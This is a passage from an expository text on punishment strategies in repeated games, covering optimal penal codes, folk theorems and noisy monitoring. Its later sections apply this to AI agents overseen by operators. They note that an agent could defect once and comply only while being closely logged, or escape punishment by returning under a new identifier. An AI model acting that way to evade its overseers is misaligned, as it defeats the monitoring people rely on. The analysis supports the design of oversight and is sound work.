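The last two responses come from Ray's notes. They treat the deviator and the other firm differently, which lowers the threshold further, but neither firm ever returns to the original agreement. Holding the deviator to 0 forever would deter cheating whenever δ is at least 1/3. The threshold is higher because the other firm must also be deterred from switching to M, which would give it 15 instead of the 7 it gets from H.

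### Why the good payoffs have to come back

Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) examines how severe a credible punishment can be in markets like this one. If all firms must act alike, the harshest credible punishment starts with a "stick", one round in which every firm produces so much that profits collapse. The "carrot" follows, as all firms return to the most profitable level of collusion that the threat of this punishment can sustain.

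The stick depends on the carrot, because a firm accepts a terrible round only if something good follows and refusing would postpone it. The better the payoffs after the punishment, the worse the bad round can be. In the three-action game at δ = 0.6, the whole path of −15 followed by 10 forever is worth exactly 0, which is the minmax payoff, so no punishment of any length could leave the deviator worse off. By contrast, permanent reversion to M is worth 7. In Abreu's market too, according to *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), the best symmetric punishment brings firms down to their minmax payoff of zero once δ is large enough. At lower values of δ, a punishment that treats firms differently can be harsher.

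*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) extended the approach to repeated games in general. Abreu's "simple" strategy profiles consist of an agreed path of play and a punishment path for each player. Whenever a player deviates alone, even from a punishment, play moves to the start of that player's punishment path. An optimal penal code punishes each player with the path of that player's worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is the harshest credible threat, so it can sustain any agreement that a credible threat can sustain.

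The harshest credible punishment deters every deviation that can be deterred at all, so players gain nothing by keeping milder punishments for smaller offenses. Ray warns that this fails without discounting. It can also fail when players move one after another within a round. Mailath's *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* gives examples in which the response has to depend on what the deviator did.

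Colombo and Labrecciosa (2005) report in *The suboptimality of optimal punishments in Cournot supergames* that, with strong enough economies of scale, firms need less patience to collude under grim trigger than under optimal penal codes. This appears to be an exception to Abreu's result. However, Abreu defines the optimal punishment as the worst equilibrium for the deviator, so no credible punishment can be harsher, and their result presumably concerns a particular stick-and-carrot scheme.

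None of this helps in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection already holds both players to their minmax payoff and only the length of the punishment is left to choose. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) treats the game as a trivial case because mutual defection has this property. At any δ, the payoffs that players can reach in a Nash equilibrium can also be reached in a subgame-perfect one.

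### Why tit-for-tat fails the test

Tit-for-tat is the best-known short punishment, largely because of two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, 14 invited strategies and a random one played 200-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other. The second had 62 entries and games of random length. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat to both and won both. Osborne cautions that few theoretical results show that tit-for-tat is robustly good.

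Tit-for-tat deters defection better than a fixed one-round punishment, which fails at every δ in the standard game. It deters a first defection when δ is at least 2/3. To end the retaliation, the defector has to cooperate while the other player defects, and gets 0 in that round instead of the 1 from mutual defection. Losing that extra point makes a single round of punishment severe enough to deter the defection.

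Tit-for-tat is nevertheless subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2 with the payoffs in Modica's notes, and never with the standard ones. To be subgame-perfect, it must leave a player nothing to gain by deviating after any of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table gives the condition for each outcome, assuming that both players follow tit-for-tat from the next round on. It uses first the payoffs in Modica's notes (3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the player defected against) and then the standard ones.

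| Previous round | Tit-for-tat's move and what follows | The other move and what follows | Condition in Modica's game | Condition in the standard game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate; steady cooperation | Defect; alternating defections | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Only the other player defected | Defect; alternating defections | Cooperate; steady cooperation | δ ≤ 1/2 | δ ≤ 2/3 |
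| Only this player defected | Cooperate; alternating defections | Defect; steady defection | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | Defect; steady defection | Cooperate; alternating defections | δ ≤ 1/2 | δ ≤ 1/4 |

The first two rows conflict because a player patient enough to resist defecting is also patient enough to overlook a defection. In Modica's game at δ = 0.9, a wronged player who retaliates gets 1.58 per round from the alternating defections that follow, while one who overlooks the defection gets 2. Tit-for-tat treats retaliation as a new offense, so each punishment provokes another. When both players enter a finite punishment together, defections during its k rounds don't count as offenses, so both can stop defecting when it ends.

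## Why would anyone carry out a costly punishment?

In the costly-punishment game, the column player loses at least 2 points per round by punishing with R instead of choosing L. Except under the limit of means, that player will accept the loss only if refusing to punish leads to something worse or punishing leads to something better.

### Punishing those who don't punish

In Rubinstein's 1979 theorem, players carry out a costly punishment because refusing would bring them something worse. The theorem uses the overtaking criterion, which counts finite losses but does not discount future payoffs. If an outcome gives every player more than their minmax payoff, the players can repeat it forever in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The strategies set a punishment for each deviation, including a refusal to punish.

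1. A player who departs alone from the agreement gets a sentence of some number of rounds, during which the others hold that player to the minmax payoff.
2. If one of the others fails to play their part, the first sentence lapses and the player who failed gets a new, usually longer one.
3. When a sentence runs out, everyone returns to the agreement.

Let h be what a player loses in each round of their own punishment, compared with the agreement. Let g be the most a player can gain per round by departing from the strategies or by cutting short someone else's punishment. The punishment for breaking the agreement lasts g/h rounds (rounded down) plus one. The punishment for refusing to punish someone with m rounds left to serve lasts m × g/h rounds (rounded down) plus one.

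For the column player in the costly-punishment game, g is 7, the difference between −1 and 6, and h is 5, the difference between 6 and the minmax payoff of 1. If the row player is due one round of punishment and the column player refuses to play R, the column player is punished for two rounds. The column player gains at most 7 by refusing and then loses 10. The row player needs no further threat to carry out this punishment, because holding the column player to 1 means playing D against L, which gives the row player 7.

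In many games the second punishment also hurts whoever carries it out. A third is then needed to enforce it, a fourth to enforce the third, and so on, with the punishments getting longer and longer. This is not a problem under the overtaking criterion, because a longer punishment always does more harm.

The threat does fail against a player who gets only the minmax payoff from the agreement, because no later punishment can make that player worse off. In Rubinstein's example, the column player is in this position, so nothing can induce them to give up even one point to punish the row player. The row player can then deviate in every round and get 2 instead of 1.

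### Why the chain of threats breaks under discounting

With discounting, even an endless punishment does only limited harm. Fudenberg and Maskin show how this affects Rubinstein's chain of threats in a game where punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B plays C | B plays D |
|---|---|---|
| A plays C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| A plays D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

C and D don't have their usual meanings here. C is the better action whatever the other player does, and D harms both players. B can hold A to the minmax payoff of 0 by playing D, but B gets −2 if A replies with C.

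Suppose the players agree to follow a public lottery. In each round, both play C with probability 3/4 and both play D with probability 1/4, so each expects 0.5 per round. Both would do better by always playing C, but a full folk theorem has to cover this agreement because it gives each player more than 0.

When the lottery calls for D, A can play C instead and get 0 rather than −1. If all rounds count equally, holding A to 0 instead of 0.5 for two rounds cancels that gain. To do this, B has to accept −2 in both rounds, whereas refusing would give B 1 immediately. B is willing to punish only if A would respond to a refusal by holding B to 0 for at least eleven rounds. Over the next twelve rounds, B would then get −2 twice and 0.5 ten times by punishing, or 1 once and 0 eleven times by refusing. Both total 1. But A would then have to be willing to accept −2 in each of the eleven rounds spent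 punishing B.

| Offense | Rounds needed if all rounds count equally | δ above which any punishment is long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the agreement | 2 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to punish that | 11 | 0.938 |
| Refusing to punish the refusal | 56 | 0.988 |
| Refusing at the next level | 281 | 0.9977 |
| Refusing at the level after that | 1,406 | 0.9995 |

Each punishment has to be about five times as long as the one before. With discounting, the chain eventually reaches a punishment that no threat can enforce, however patient the players are. At δ = 0.9, for instance, B is supposed to punish A's first offense for three rounds, but saves 6.42 points by refusing. Even if A then held B to 0 forever, B would lose only about 3.6 points. B therefore doesn't punish, and A has no reason to keep to the agreement. With a higher δ, the same failure happens at a later punishment in the chain.

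### Two players who punish each other

Fudenberg and Maskin's first repair, their Theorem 1, replaces the chain with a single punishment that both players enter.

1. Both players follow the agreement.
2. If either departs from it, each plays the action that minmaxes the other, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. If either departs during those rounds, the count starts again from the beginning.
4. When both have completed the rounds, they return to the agreement.

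In the game above, this means both players play D and get −1 each, and one round is enough. A player who breaks the agreement gains 1 but gets −1 instead of 0.5 in the next round, a loss of 1.5δ. A player who plays C during the punishment also gains 1 and has the same loss, because the punishment is repeated in the next round. Neither deviation is profitable when δ is at least 2/3, a threshold the old chain required for its first threat alone.

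The rule works because a player can't get back to the agreement without going through the punishment. Refusing only postpones the return, as in Abreu's stick-and-carrot schemes. (Since both players lose from the punishment, they might prefer to call it off together, which is the problem of renegotiation.)

The same reasoning limits how long the punishment can be. The bad rounds and the return to the agreement must together be worth at least the minmax payoff, or a player would rather refuse forever. With δ at 0.9, three rounds at −1 meet this condition, but four don't. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore choose a punishment long enough to deter cheating but short enough that the players will complete it.

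This construction covers every strictly individually rational payoff profile of a two-player game, provided that both players are patient enough.

### One round of punishment in the costly-punishment game

The same repair works for the agreement to play U and L, which gives each player 6. To minmax each other, the row player chooses D and the column player chooses R, which gives them 0 and −1. The punishment lasts one round and restarts if either player departs from it.

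The row player can cheat by choosing D against L. The payoffs are then 7, 0, 6, 6, … instead of 6, 6, 6, 6, …, so cheating doesn't pay if

7 − 6 ≤ δ(6 − 0), which gives δ ≥ 1/6.

In the punishment round, the column player can choose L instead of R and get 1 rather than −1. The punishment then starts again. Refusing gives 1, −1, 6, 6, … and complying gives −1, 6, 6, 6, …, so the column player complies if

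1 − (−1) ≤ δ(6 − (−1)), which gives δ ≥ 2/7.

The row player gets 0 from either action in the punishment round, so it can't gain by deviating there. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 2/7 (about 0.286). When δ is between 1/6 and 2/7, certain punishment would deter the row player, but the column player wouldn't carry it out.

The row player's choice of D during the punishment also matters, although the row player gets 0 either way. If the row player chose U, the column player could get 6 by going back to L. By refusing to punish, the column player would then gain 7 now and lose 7 one round later, so it would refuse at every δ below 1. Choosing D makes an early return to L much less attractive.

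A longer punishment makes the condition harder to meet. If the punishment lasts k rounds, a column player who refuses at the start still delays the return to 6 by one round, but that return is now k rounds away, so the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 2/7.

| Rounds of punishment (k) | Row player deterred from δ = | Column player complies from δ = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.535 |
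| 3 | 0.143 | 0.659 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.882 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, extra rounds of punishment let less patient players cooperate. In this game, they barely affect the row player, who was already easy to deter, and they require far more patience from the column player. When punishing is costly, the best punishment is the shortest one that deters.

### Rewarding the punishers

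With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everyone at once. For example, player 3 may need to take one action to help punish player 1 and a different action to punish player 2. Fudenberg and Maskin's second repair, Theorem 2, rewards the punishers afterward.

1. Everyone follows the agreement.
2. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds.
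3. Afterwards, play moves to a new path. Each punisher gets a little more per round on it than they would have gotten if they had been the one punished.
4. If anyone departs in step 2 or 3, step 2 begins again with that player as the target.

Suppose everyone gets 5 per round under the agreement. A punishment lasts three rounds, during which the target gets 0 per round and each punisher gets −2. From then on, the target gets 4 per round and each punisher gets 4.5. A punisher who refuses can get 6 immediately, but then becomes the target, getting 0 for three rounds and 4 per round after that. Refusing brings an early gain of about 8 points but loses the punisher half a point in every later round, so a punisher with δ above about 0.95 complies. Any bonus for punishing, however small, is enough if the players are patient enough, because the bonus continues forever and the losses from punishing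 last only three rounds.

After the harsh part of this punishment ends, the players switch permanently to play that gives the original offender less than the first agreement did. In the proof for the limit of means, everyone instead returns to the first agreement.

The bonus also requires that payoffs can vary player by player, so that player 2 can get a little more without player 1 also getting more. Fudenberg and Maskin call their condition full dimensionality. With three players, it means the feasible payoff profiles fill a solid region of space instead of lying on a plane or a line.

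### When everyone shares the same payoff

Their Example 3 shows what can happen without this condition. Each of three players chooses one of two actions. Everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the minmax payoff is 0, and a folk theorem should allow average payoffs just above 0.

Yet at every δ below 1, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4. The proof has two steps.

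In any plan for a single round, even one in which players randomize, at least two of the three players must each choose the same action with probability 1/2 or more, because there are only two actions. The third player can choose that action too, and all three then match with probability at least 1/4. So some player can always get an expected payoff of at least 1/4 in that round.

Let α be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. In an equilibrium with this payoff, the player who can get 1/4 now by deviating can still expect an average of at least α afterwards, because no credible punishment is worse than that. The deviation is unprofitable only if α is at least (1 − δ)/4 + δα, which means that α is at least 1/4.

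Any punishment hurts the punishers as much as the offender, and any reward for the punishers also goes to the offender. An average payoff of 0.01 is possible under the limit of means, but at δ = 0.99999 the lowest possible average payoff is 0.25. The result without discounting is therefore a poor guide even for extremely patient players.

Later work established how much of the folk theorem survives. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) builds on Quan Wen's 1994 idea of the effective minmax payoff. Players whose payoffs always rise and fall together count as a group, and their effective minmax payoff is the lowest the group can be held to when the member best placed to escape a punishment does so. It is 1/4 in Example 3, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium of any game can give a player less than this payoff.

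The theorem doesn't need full dimensionality. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) show in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that it's enough for no two players to have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, which means both players rank all lotteries over outcomes the same way. When no pair is equivalent, each player can have a punishment path that is worse for them than any other player's punishment path, which is all the reward scheme requires. For many games the condition is also necessary, so a single pair of players with equivalent payoffs can make the theorem fail.

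The punishment has a random length. After each round of minmaxing, a public lottery continues the punishment with probability q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) rounds on average. For very patient players, the earlier calculation of deterrence still applies, with this average length in place of k. Players don't have to count the rounds, but they must all see the lottery's result.

### When nobody knows the exact discount factor

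Some punishments work only if the punisher is unpredictable, and these need more carefully set rewards. Suppose B can keep A's payoff low only by tossing a coin to choose between two actions, and one of them gives B one more point than the other. B would prefer to take that action every time, and A could predict this and escape the punishment. The other players can't punish B for skipping the coin toss, because they see only the action B takes.

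In *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) describe the solution, which is to make later payoffs depend on what the punisher earned during the punishment. Any extra earnings are offset exactly, after discounting, by lower payoffs later, so the punisher has no reason to prefer one action to the other. They note that the difficulty doesn't arise under the limit of means.

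B will toss the coin only if the bonus exactly makes up for the missing point. If the bonus comes one round later, it must be 1/δ, which is 1.11 at δ = 0.9. If B's true δ is 0.95, that bonus is worth 1.06 now, so B always chooses the action with the lower immediate payoff. If B's true δ is 0.85, the bonus is worth only 0.94, so B always chooses the action with the higher one.

In practice, nobody knows δ precisely, especially when it stands for the chance that the interaction continues. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which equilibria hold at every δ above some threshold, even if the players' discount factors differ. They call these Blackwell equilibria, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced the criterion for decisions by a single person.

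Punishments with fixed actions can pass this test. In the costly-punishment game, the one-round punishment with a restart works at every δ from 2/7 upwards, so the players need to know only that δ is at least 2/7. Nash reversion also works. By contrast, tit-for-tat in Modica's game is subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2.

A randomized punishment can be an equilibrium across a range of discount factors δ only if every action it might call for gives the punisher the same payoff in that round. The punisher is willing to randomize between two actions only if their total values are equal. The difference in total value is the difference in payoff this round, plus δ times the difference next round, plus δ² times the difference in the round after that, and so on. This sum can be zero at every δ in the range only if every term is zero. The payoffs this round must therefore be equal, and later bonuses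 cannot make up for a difference.

In one of their examples, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a coin between two actions, but one of these is always better for player 2. A different mixture, between two actions that are equally good for player 2, holds player 1 only to 3/4. If player 2 doesn't randomize at all, player 1 can get 1. So when the discount factor is uncertain, the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

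Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games with perfect monitoring, in which everyone sees every action, using this higher floor in place of the minmax payoff. Unlike Fudenberg and Maskin, they require full dimensionality even for two players. The loss is modest under perfect monitoring, and there is none in the prisoner's dilemma because the punishing action is fixed.

The problem is much greater when each player gets only a private signal of what the others did. If those signals are independent given the players' actions, and no signal rules out any action, only defection in every round survives in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation under such signals depends on keeping players exactly indifferent, which requires an exact value of δ. This kind of independence is a special case.

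### Punishment by an operator

All of these repairs are needed because the punishers are also players. An operator or platform outside the game can remove this difficulty. Suppose a platform in the costly-punishment game suspends the row player for one round after cheating, so that the row player gets 0 in that round. The row player is still deterred from cheating when δ is at least 1/6. The condition that δ be at least 2/7 disappears, because the column player no longer has to carry out the punishment.

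An operator may also be able to solve the problem in Example 3. Agents that share a single payoff can't punish one agent separately, but an operator could cut that agent's computing budget or charge it a fee. This helps only if the agent cares about its own budget or fees. If it cares only about the team's result, suspending it still hurts every member equally.

Randomizing is easier for an operator too. If auditing and not auditing give it the same payoff, it can choose between them at random, whatever its discount factor, and nobody needs to fine-tune a later reward.

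But an operator with no stake in the outcome also has no reason to act. Like the punishers under the limit of means, it is indifferent, so any small cost would make it prefer not to act. Real sanctions have costs. A suspended agent does no work and pays no fees, and closer logging uses storage and reviewers' time.

An operator with its own payoffs is another player whose threats must be credible. Suppose a platform loses 2 points in fees when it suspends an offender. If it lets an offense pass, customers lose confidence and it earns 1 point less in every later round. It will suspend the offender only if 2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which requires a δ of at least 2/3, far more patience than the column player needed. The customers' response is also a punishment, and it works only if leaving is in their interest.

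An operator's willingness to punish also depends on how it earns its money. A platform that takes a fixed percentage of one agent's earnings, and has no other income or costs, has payoffs equivalent to that agent's, as Abreu and colleagues define equivalence. Anything that later rewards the platform for suspending the agent would therefore reward the agent too. A platform that collects fees from many agents with different interests can give up one agent's fees for a few rounds to protect the rest.

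An operator can also commit to punishment in advance by having software suspend offenders automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether each suspension is worthwhile. But the operator can still switch the software off, and it will face that choice when the software is about to suspend an important customer's agent.

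## How do logs and gaps in the record change the punishment?

So far, we have assumed that all players see exactly what the others did. Monitoring is imperfect when they rely instead on a log, an invoice or a market price, which can show a defection that never happened (a false alarm) or miss one that did. Players have to respond to alarms to give each other a reason to cooperate. Because some alarms are false, they will sometimes punish a player who cooperated, even if nobody ever defects.

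Errors in the record strengthen the case for finite punishment. When records are perfect, players following grim trigger never carry out the endless punishment, so its length does not reduce their payoffs. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each round, a false alarm starts the punishment after about 20 rounds on average, and the players never cooperate again.

### Price wars that nobody deserved

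The argument goes back to Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on total output and random swings in demand.

The firms agree on a trigger price, and each produces its share of a restricted output until the market price falls below it. Then they all switch to the higher output of the one-round equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price. When the price war ends, they return to the restricted output.

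In equilibrium, no firm cheats. Each firm can work out that complying is best for its rivals too, so it knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms still fight the price war, because if they excused low prices, each of them could overproduce and blame demand. Once the others have raised their output, no firm gains by holding back alone, because the price war is an equilibrium of the single-round game.

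Green and Porter showed that a working cartel can produce recurring price wars, which many economists had taken as a sign of firms trying and failing to form a cartel. They added in a footnote that firms do best by giving up some profit in normal periods, because a smaller temptation to cheat allows rarer or shorter price wars.

### What a false alarm costs

The same trade-off appears in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Suppose δ is 0.95 and both players read the same log. After any round in which both cooperate, the log wrongly records a defection with probability f = 0.05. When it does, both players defect for the next k rounds, whatever the log records during that time, and then return to cooperation.

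Let V be the value of the game, as an average per round, when the players are about to cooperate, and W its value when a punishment is about to start. Then

V = (1 − δ) × 3 + δ[(1 − f)V + fW]

W = (1 − δᵏ) × 1 + δᵏV

Substituting W into the first equation gives

V = 1 + 2(1 − δ) / [1 − δ + fδ(1 − δᵏ)].

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and the rest is the benefit of cooperating, which shrinks as alarms become more frequent or punishments get longer. Green and Porter's formula for the value of a cartel has the same form. For k = 2, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.0475 × 0.0975 = 0.0546, so V is 1 + 0.1/0.0546, or 2.83.

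The punishment must also deter real defections. Let d be the probability that a defection sets off an alarm. A player who defects gains 2 points now and raises the chance of a punishment from f to d, so defecting doesn't pay if

2(1 − δ) ≤ δ(d − f)(V − W).

With the values of V and W filled in, this becomes

(d − 2f)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 1.

With perfect records, d is 1 and f is 0, so the condition reduces to the earlier one for finite punishment. False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. The defector might have been punished anyway, and the cooperation the defector stands to lose is worth less because false alarms will keep interrupting it. If the log catches every defection, the discounted sum must reach 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

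| Rounds of punishment (k) | δ + … + δᵏ | Deters defection? | Value per round if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | No | (2.91) |
| 2 | 1.85 | Yes | 2.83 |
| 3 | 2.71 | Yes | 2.76 |
| 5 | 4.30 | Yes | 2.65 |
| 10 | 7.62 | Yes | 2.45 |
| Endless | 19 | Yes | 2.03 |

Punishing for only one round would lose the fewest points, but players wouldn't cooperate under so short a punishment. Two rounds are enough to keep them cooperating, and any more lose points unnecessarily. With endless punishment, players lose almost half of the 2 points per round that cooperation adds.

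Extra rounds of punishment now lower players' average payoffs even under the limit of means. In the long run, players spend 9 percent of rounds in punishment with k = 2 and 13 percent with k = 3, which gives averages of 2.82 and 2.74. Under endless punishment the average is 1, because a false alarm is certain to trigger it eventually.

People may not use finite punishment even though it loses them less than permanent punishment. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment that found some support for Green and Porter's theory, but permanent price wars described the data better than temporary ones.

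### When the log misses defections

Now suppose the log records only half of all defections, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. The discounted sum must reach 1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5. Two rounds of punishment give only 1.85, so they no longer deter defection, but three rounds give 2.71, which is enough.

| Share of defections the log catches | Shortest punishment that deters | Value per round |
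|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2.83 |
| 75% | 2 | 2.83 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.76 |
| 30% | 6 | 2.60 |
| 20% | 15 | 2.32 |
| 15% | No length is enough | 1 |

Gaps in the log hurt cooperating players only indirectly. The players need longer punishments to make up for the gaps, and they go through those longer punishments after every false alarm.

If an operator responds to an alarm by logging an agent more closely for a while, an agent that always complies loses nothing, so a false alarm does little harm. But closer logging can't deter defection on its own, because an agent could defect once, keep the 2 points and comply while the operator is watching. The operator still needs a punishment, though a shorter one may be enough while the closer logging lasts. If the log goes from catching half of all defections to catching all of them, two rounds may be enough instead of three.

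### Ignoring some of the alarms

When the log catches every defection, one round of punishment is too short to deter defection, and two rounds are longer than necessary. The players can keep the two-round punishment but use a public lottery that gives each alarm a 40% chance of being cancelled. This still deters defection and raises the value of cooperation from 2.83 to 2.89.

This is the best they can do as long as each alarm costs both players equally. To deter a gain of 2, an alarm must cost a player at least 2/(d − f) points. False alarms impose that loss in a share f of cooperative rounds, so V can be at most

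3 − 2f/(d − f).

With d = 1 and f = 0.05, the limit is 2.895. Better records that cut the false-alarm rate to 1 percent raise it to 2.98. Greater patience doesn't raise it, because the discount factor doesn't appear in the formula.

Players can often choose which signals trigger punishment. Firms could combine a high trigger price with short price wars, or a low one with severe price wars. The economist David Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that milder punishments after a wider range of signals generally waste more, because the wider range is worse at separating good behavior from bad. In the optimal cartel he describes, from his work with Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti, the firms start either the best or the worst equilibrium afresh after each period. The length of a price war then depends on the prices that follow, so Green and Porter's fixed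 length is simple but not generally optimal.

### Naming the right agent

Green and Porter's firms punish everyone because they cannot single out a suspect. In the prisoner's dilemma, each round of mutual defection gives the two players a total of 2 points, instead of the 6 they get from mutual cooperation. If the players can identify the defector from the log, the defector can instead be punished by cooperating for one round while the other player defects, after which both return to cooperation. The payoffs in that round are 0 and 5, so the total is only 1 point lower than under mutual cooperation.

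Suppose that false alarms still occur in 5 percent of cooperative rounds and name each player equally often, and that the log is reliable during the punishment itself. If a named player refuses to cooperate, the punishment starts again. Each player can then expect

V = (3 + 2.5fδ)/(1 + fδ) = 2.98.

This is well above the 2.895 limit for punishments that hurt both players. A defector gains 2 points and loses almost 3 in the next round. Refusing the punishment doesn't help, because the defector gets 1 point instead of 0 but postpones the return to cooperation.

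But the log has to identify the right player. If B defects and the log records A as the defector, A cooperates while B defects again and gets another 5. With this one-round punishment, the log must identify the right player for at least 83 percent of defections, or players gain by defecting. A log that reliably detects defections but identifies the defector no better than chance does not usefully deter defection here, though it would be enough if the punishment were mutual defection.

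When public signals are noisy, sufficiently patient players can still reach the payoffs in the folk theorem if the signals satisfy a condition called pairwise identifiability. Roughly, this means that a deviation by one player changes the signals differently from a deviation by another. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to a 1994 paper by Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin.

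When hundreds of copies of a model are active, an activity log alone may show that one of them broke an agreement but not which one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers for individual agents, which can show which copy did it, and ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company. An identifier also has to last, because an agent that can return under a new one after defecting keeps the 5 points and avoids the punishment, unless the operator behind both identifiers has to answer for it.

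### Testing a whole record

A single signal is weak evidence, so players may prefer to wait for more evidence before punishing. Capitaine and colleagues analyze this for players who have agreed to randomize in every round and who can see each other's actions but not the coin tosses that determined them.

In the "anytime" test, the other players keep a running product for each player. After each action, they multiply the product by how often the player has chosen that action so far, divided by how often the agreement calls for it. They add one to each count so that no frequency starts at zero. The product tends to stay small if the player complies and to grow if the player doesn't. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that a complying player's product ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ.

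With two players and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the threshold is 40. Suppose a player should choose heads or tails with equal probability in each round. If the player chooses heads in 35 of 70 rounds, the product is about 0.15. If the player chooses heads in 49 of 70, it is about 43, and everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game. The 5 percent limit applies to the chance of a false alarm over the whole endless game, whereas the log in the earlier example produced false alarms in 5 percent of cooperative rounds.

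Capitaine and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem for this strategy. If the agreement gives each player at least as much as the punishing equilibrium does, sufficiently patient players get almost the agreed payoffs, and none of them can gain more than a little by switching to a different fixed mixture of actions. A player can change its action probabilities slightly for a long time without detection, but gains very little by doing so.

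The restriction to fixed mixtures matters because the test counts all past actions equally, so a player can build up a good record and then exploit it. At the start of the game, nine heads in a row push the product past 40. After 1,000 rounds with exactly 500 heads, it takes 126 heads in a row to pass 40.

Their "batch" version fixes this problem. The players divide the game into blocks of equal length, check at the end of each block whether the frequencies were close enough to the agreed ones, and then disregard that block, so an old record no longer protects anyone. The resulting strategies withstand every kind of deviation and are approximately subgame-perfect after all but a small share of possible histories.

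This protection has two drawbacks. First, an honest player's block will eventually look suspicious by chance, so permanent punishment begins with probability one even if everyone complies. Capitaine and colleagues argue that this happens late enough, on average, to have little effect on payoffs. Second, the blocks are very long. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two players, two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds and requires players to discount each round by only a few billionths. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but shorter blocks may work in practice.

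In both versions the punishment lasts forever, so players can't recover from a false alarm. They could recover if the punishment were finite, but the theorems don't cover that case.

### How much of the log must players keep?

The batch test works because players forget. A strategy has bounded recall if it depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds. Finite punishment requires players to know how many rounds of punishment remain, but even with bounded recall they can often work this out from their recent actions.

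Suppose both players keep accurate records of only the last k rounds and follow one rule: defect if exactly one player defected in any of those rounds, and otherwise cooperate. If B defects alone, both players defect for the next k rounds, until B's defection drops out of the record. Both then cooperate again, without having to count the rounds of punishment. If one player cooperates too early while the other is still defecting, that round also has a single defector, so the punishment restarts.

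In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a two-round record is therefore enough for a two-round punishment, and the strategies are subgame-perfect when δ is at least 0.618. Grim trigger needs only a one-round record because its punishment never ends. A player can cooperate if both cooperated in the last round and defect otherwise, so each round of mutual defection leads to another.

More complicated agreements can make the record ambiguous. Suppose the players alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only A defects, and they keep a one-round record. B defects in a round meant for mutual cooperation and gets 5 points. A defects in the next round to start the punishment, but B cooperates. The record now shows that only A defected, just as it would if B had complied all along, so they return to mutual cooperation. B has gained 2 points without facing a real punishment. A two-round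 record would still have included B's defection.

Players can avoid such confusion by marking each stage of a punishment with a distinctive pattern of actions. Mehmet Barlo, Guilherme Carmona and Hamid Sabourian showed in 2009 that a folk theorem holds even when players remember only the previous round, if they can vary their actions continuously. A firm, for example, could use tiny differences in its price to show which stage of a punishment it is in. In 2016 the three researchers proved a folk theorem for games with finitely many actions in which players remember a limited number of rounds. That number depends on the game and the agreement, but not on how long the game has lasted.

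A short record also helps when the players' logs disagree. Suppose A's log wrongly shows that B defected in round 3, while B's log correctly shows that both cooperated. The table compares the two-round record with two-round punishments that each player starts and counts separately. Each pair lists A's action first.

| Rule | Round 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round record | CC | DC | DD | DD | CC | CC | CC |
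| Each player counts separately | CC | DC | DD | CD | DC | DD | CD |

With the two-round record, both players see A's unexpected defection in round 4, so they start the punishment together and their disagreement drops out of the record. If they kept separate counts instead, they would keep punishing each other forever, as they did earlier after a single mistake. Mailath and Wojciech Olszewski used this advantage of short records in 2011 to prove a folk theorem for players whose private records are almost perfect and almost always agree.

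### When longer histories lower cooperation

In theory, a longer log can't hurt, because a player can always ignore the older part. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents built on large language models, which read a written record of past play before choosing their actions. Two or three agents running the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues let the agents see 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 past rounds. They told the agents that another round would follow with 99 percent probability and asked them to maximize their long-run payoff.

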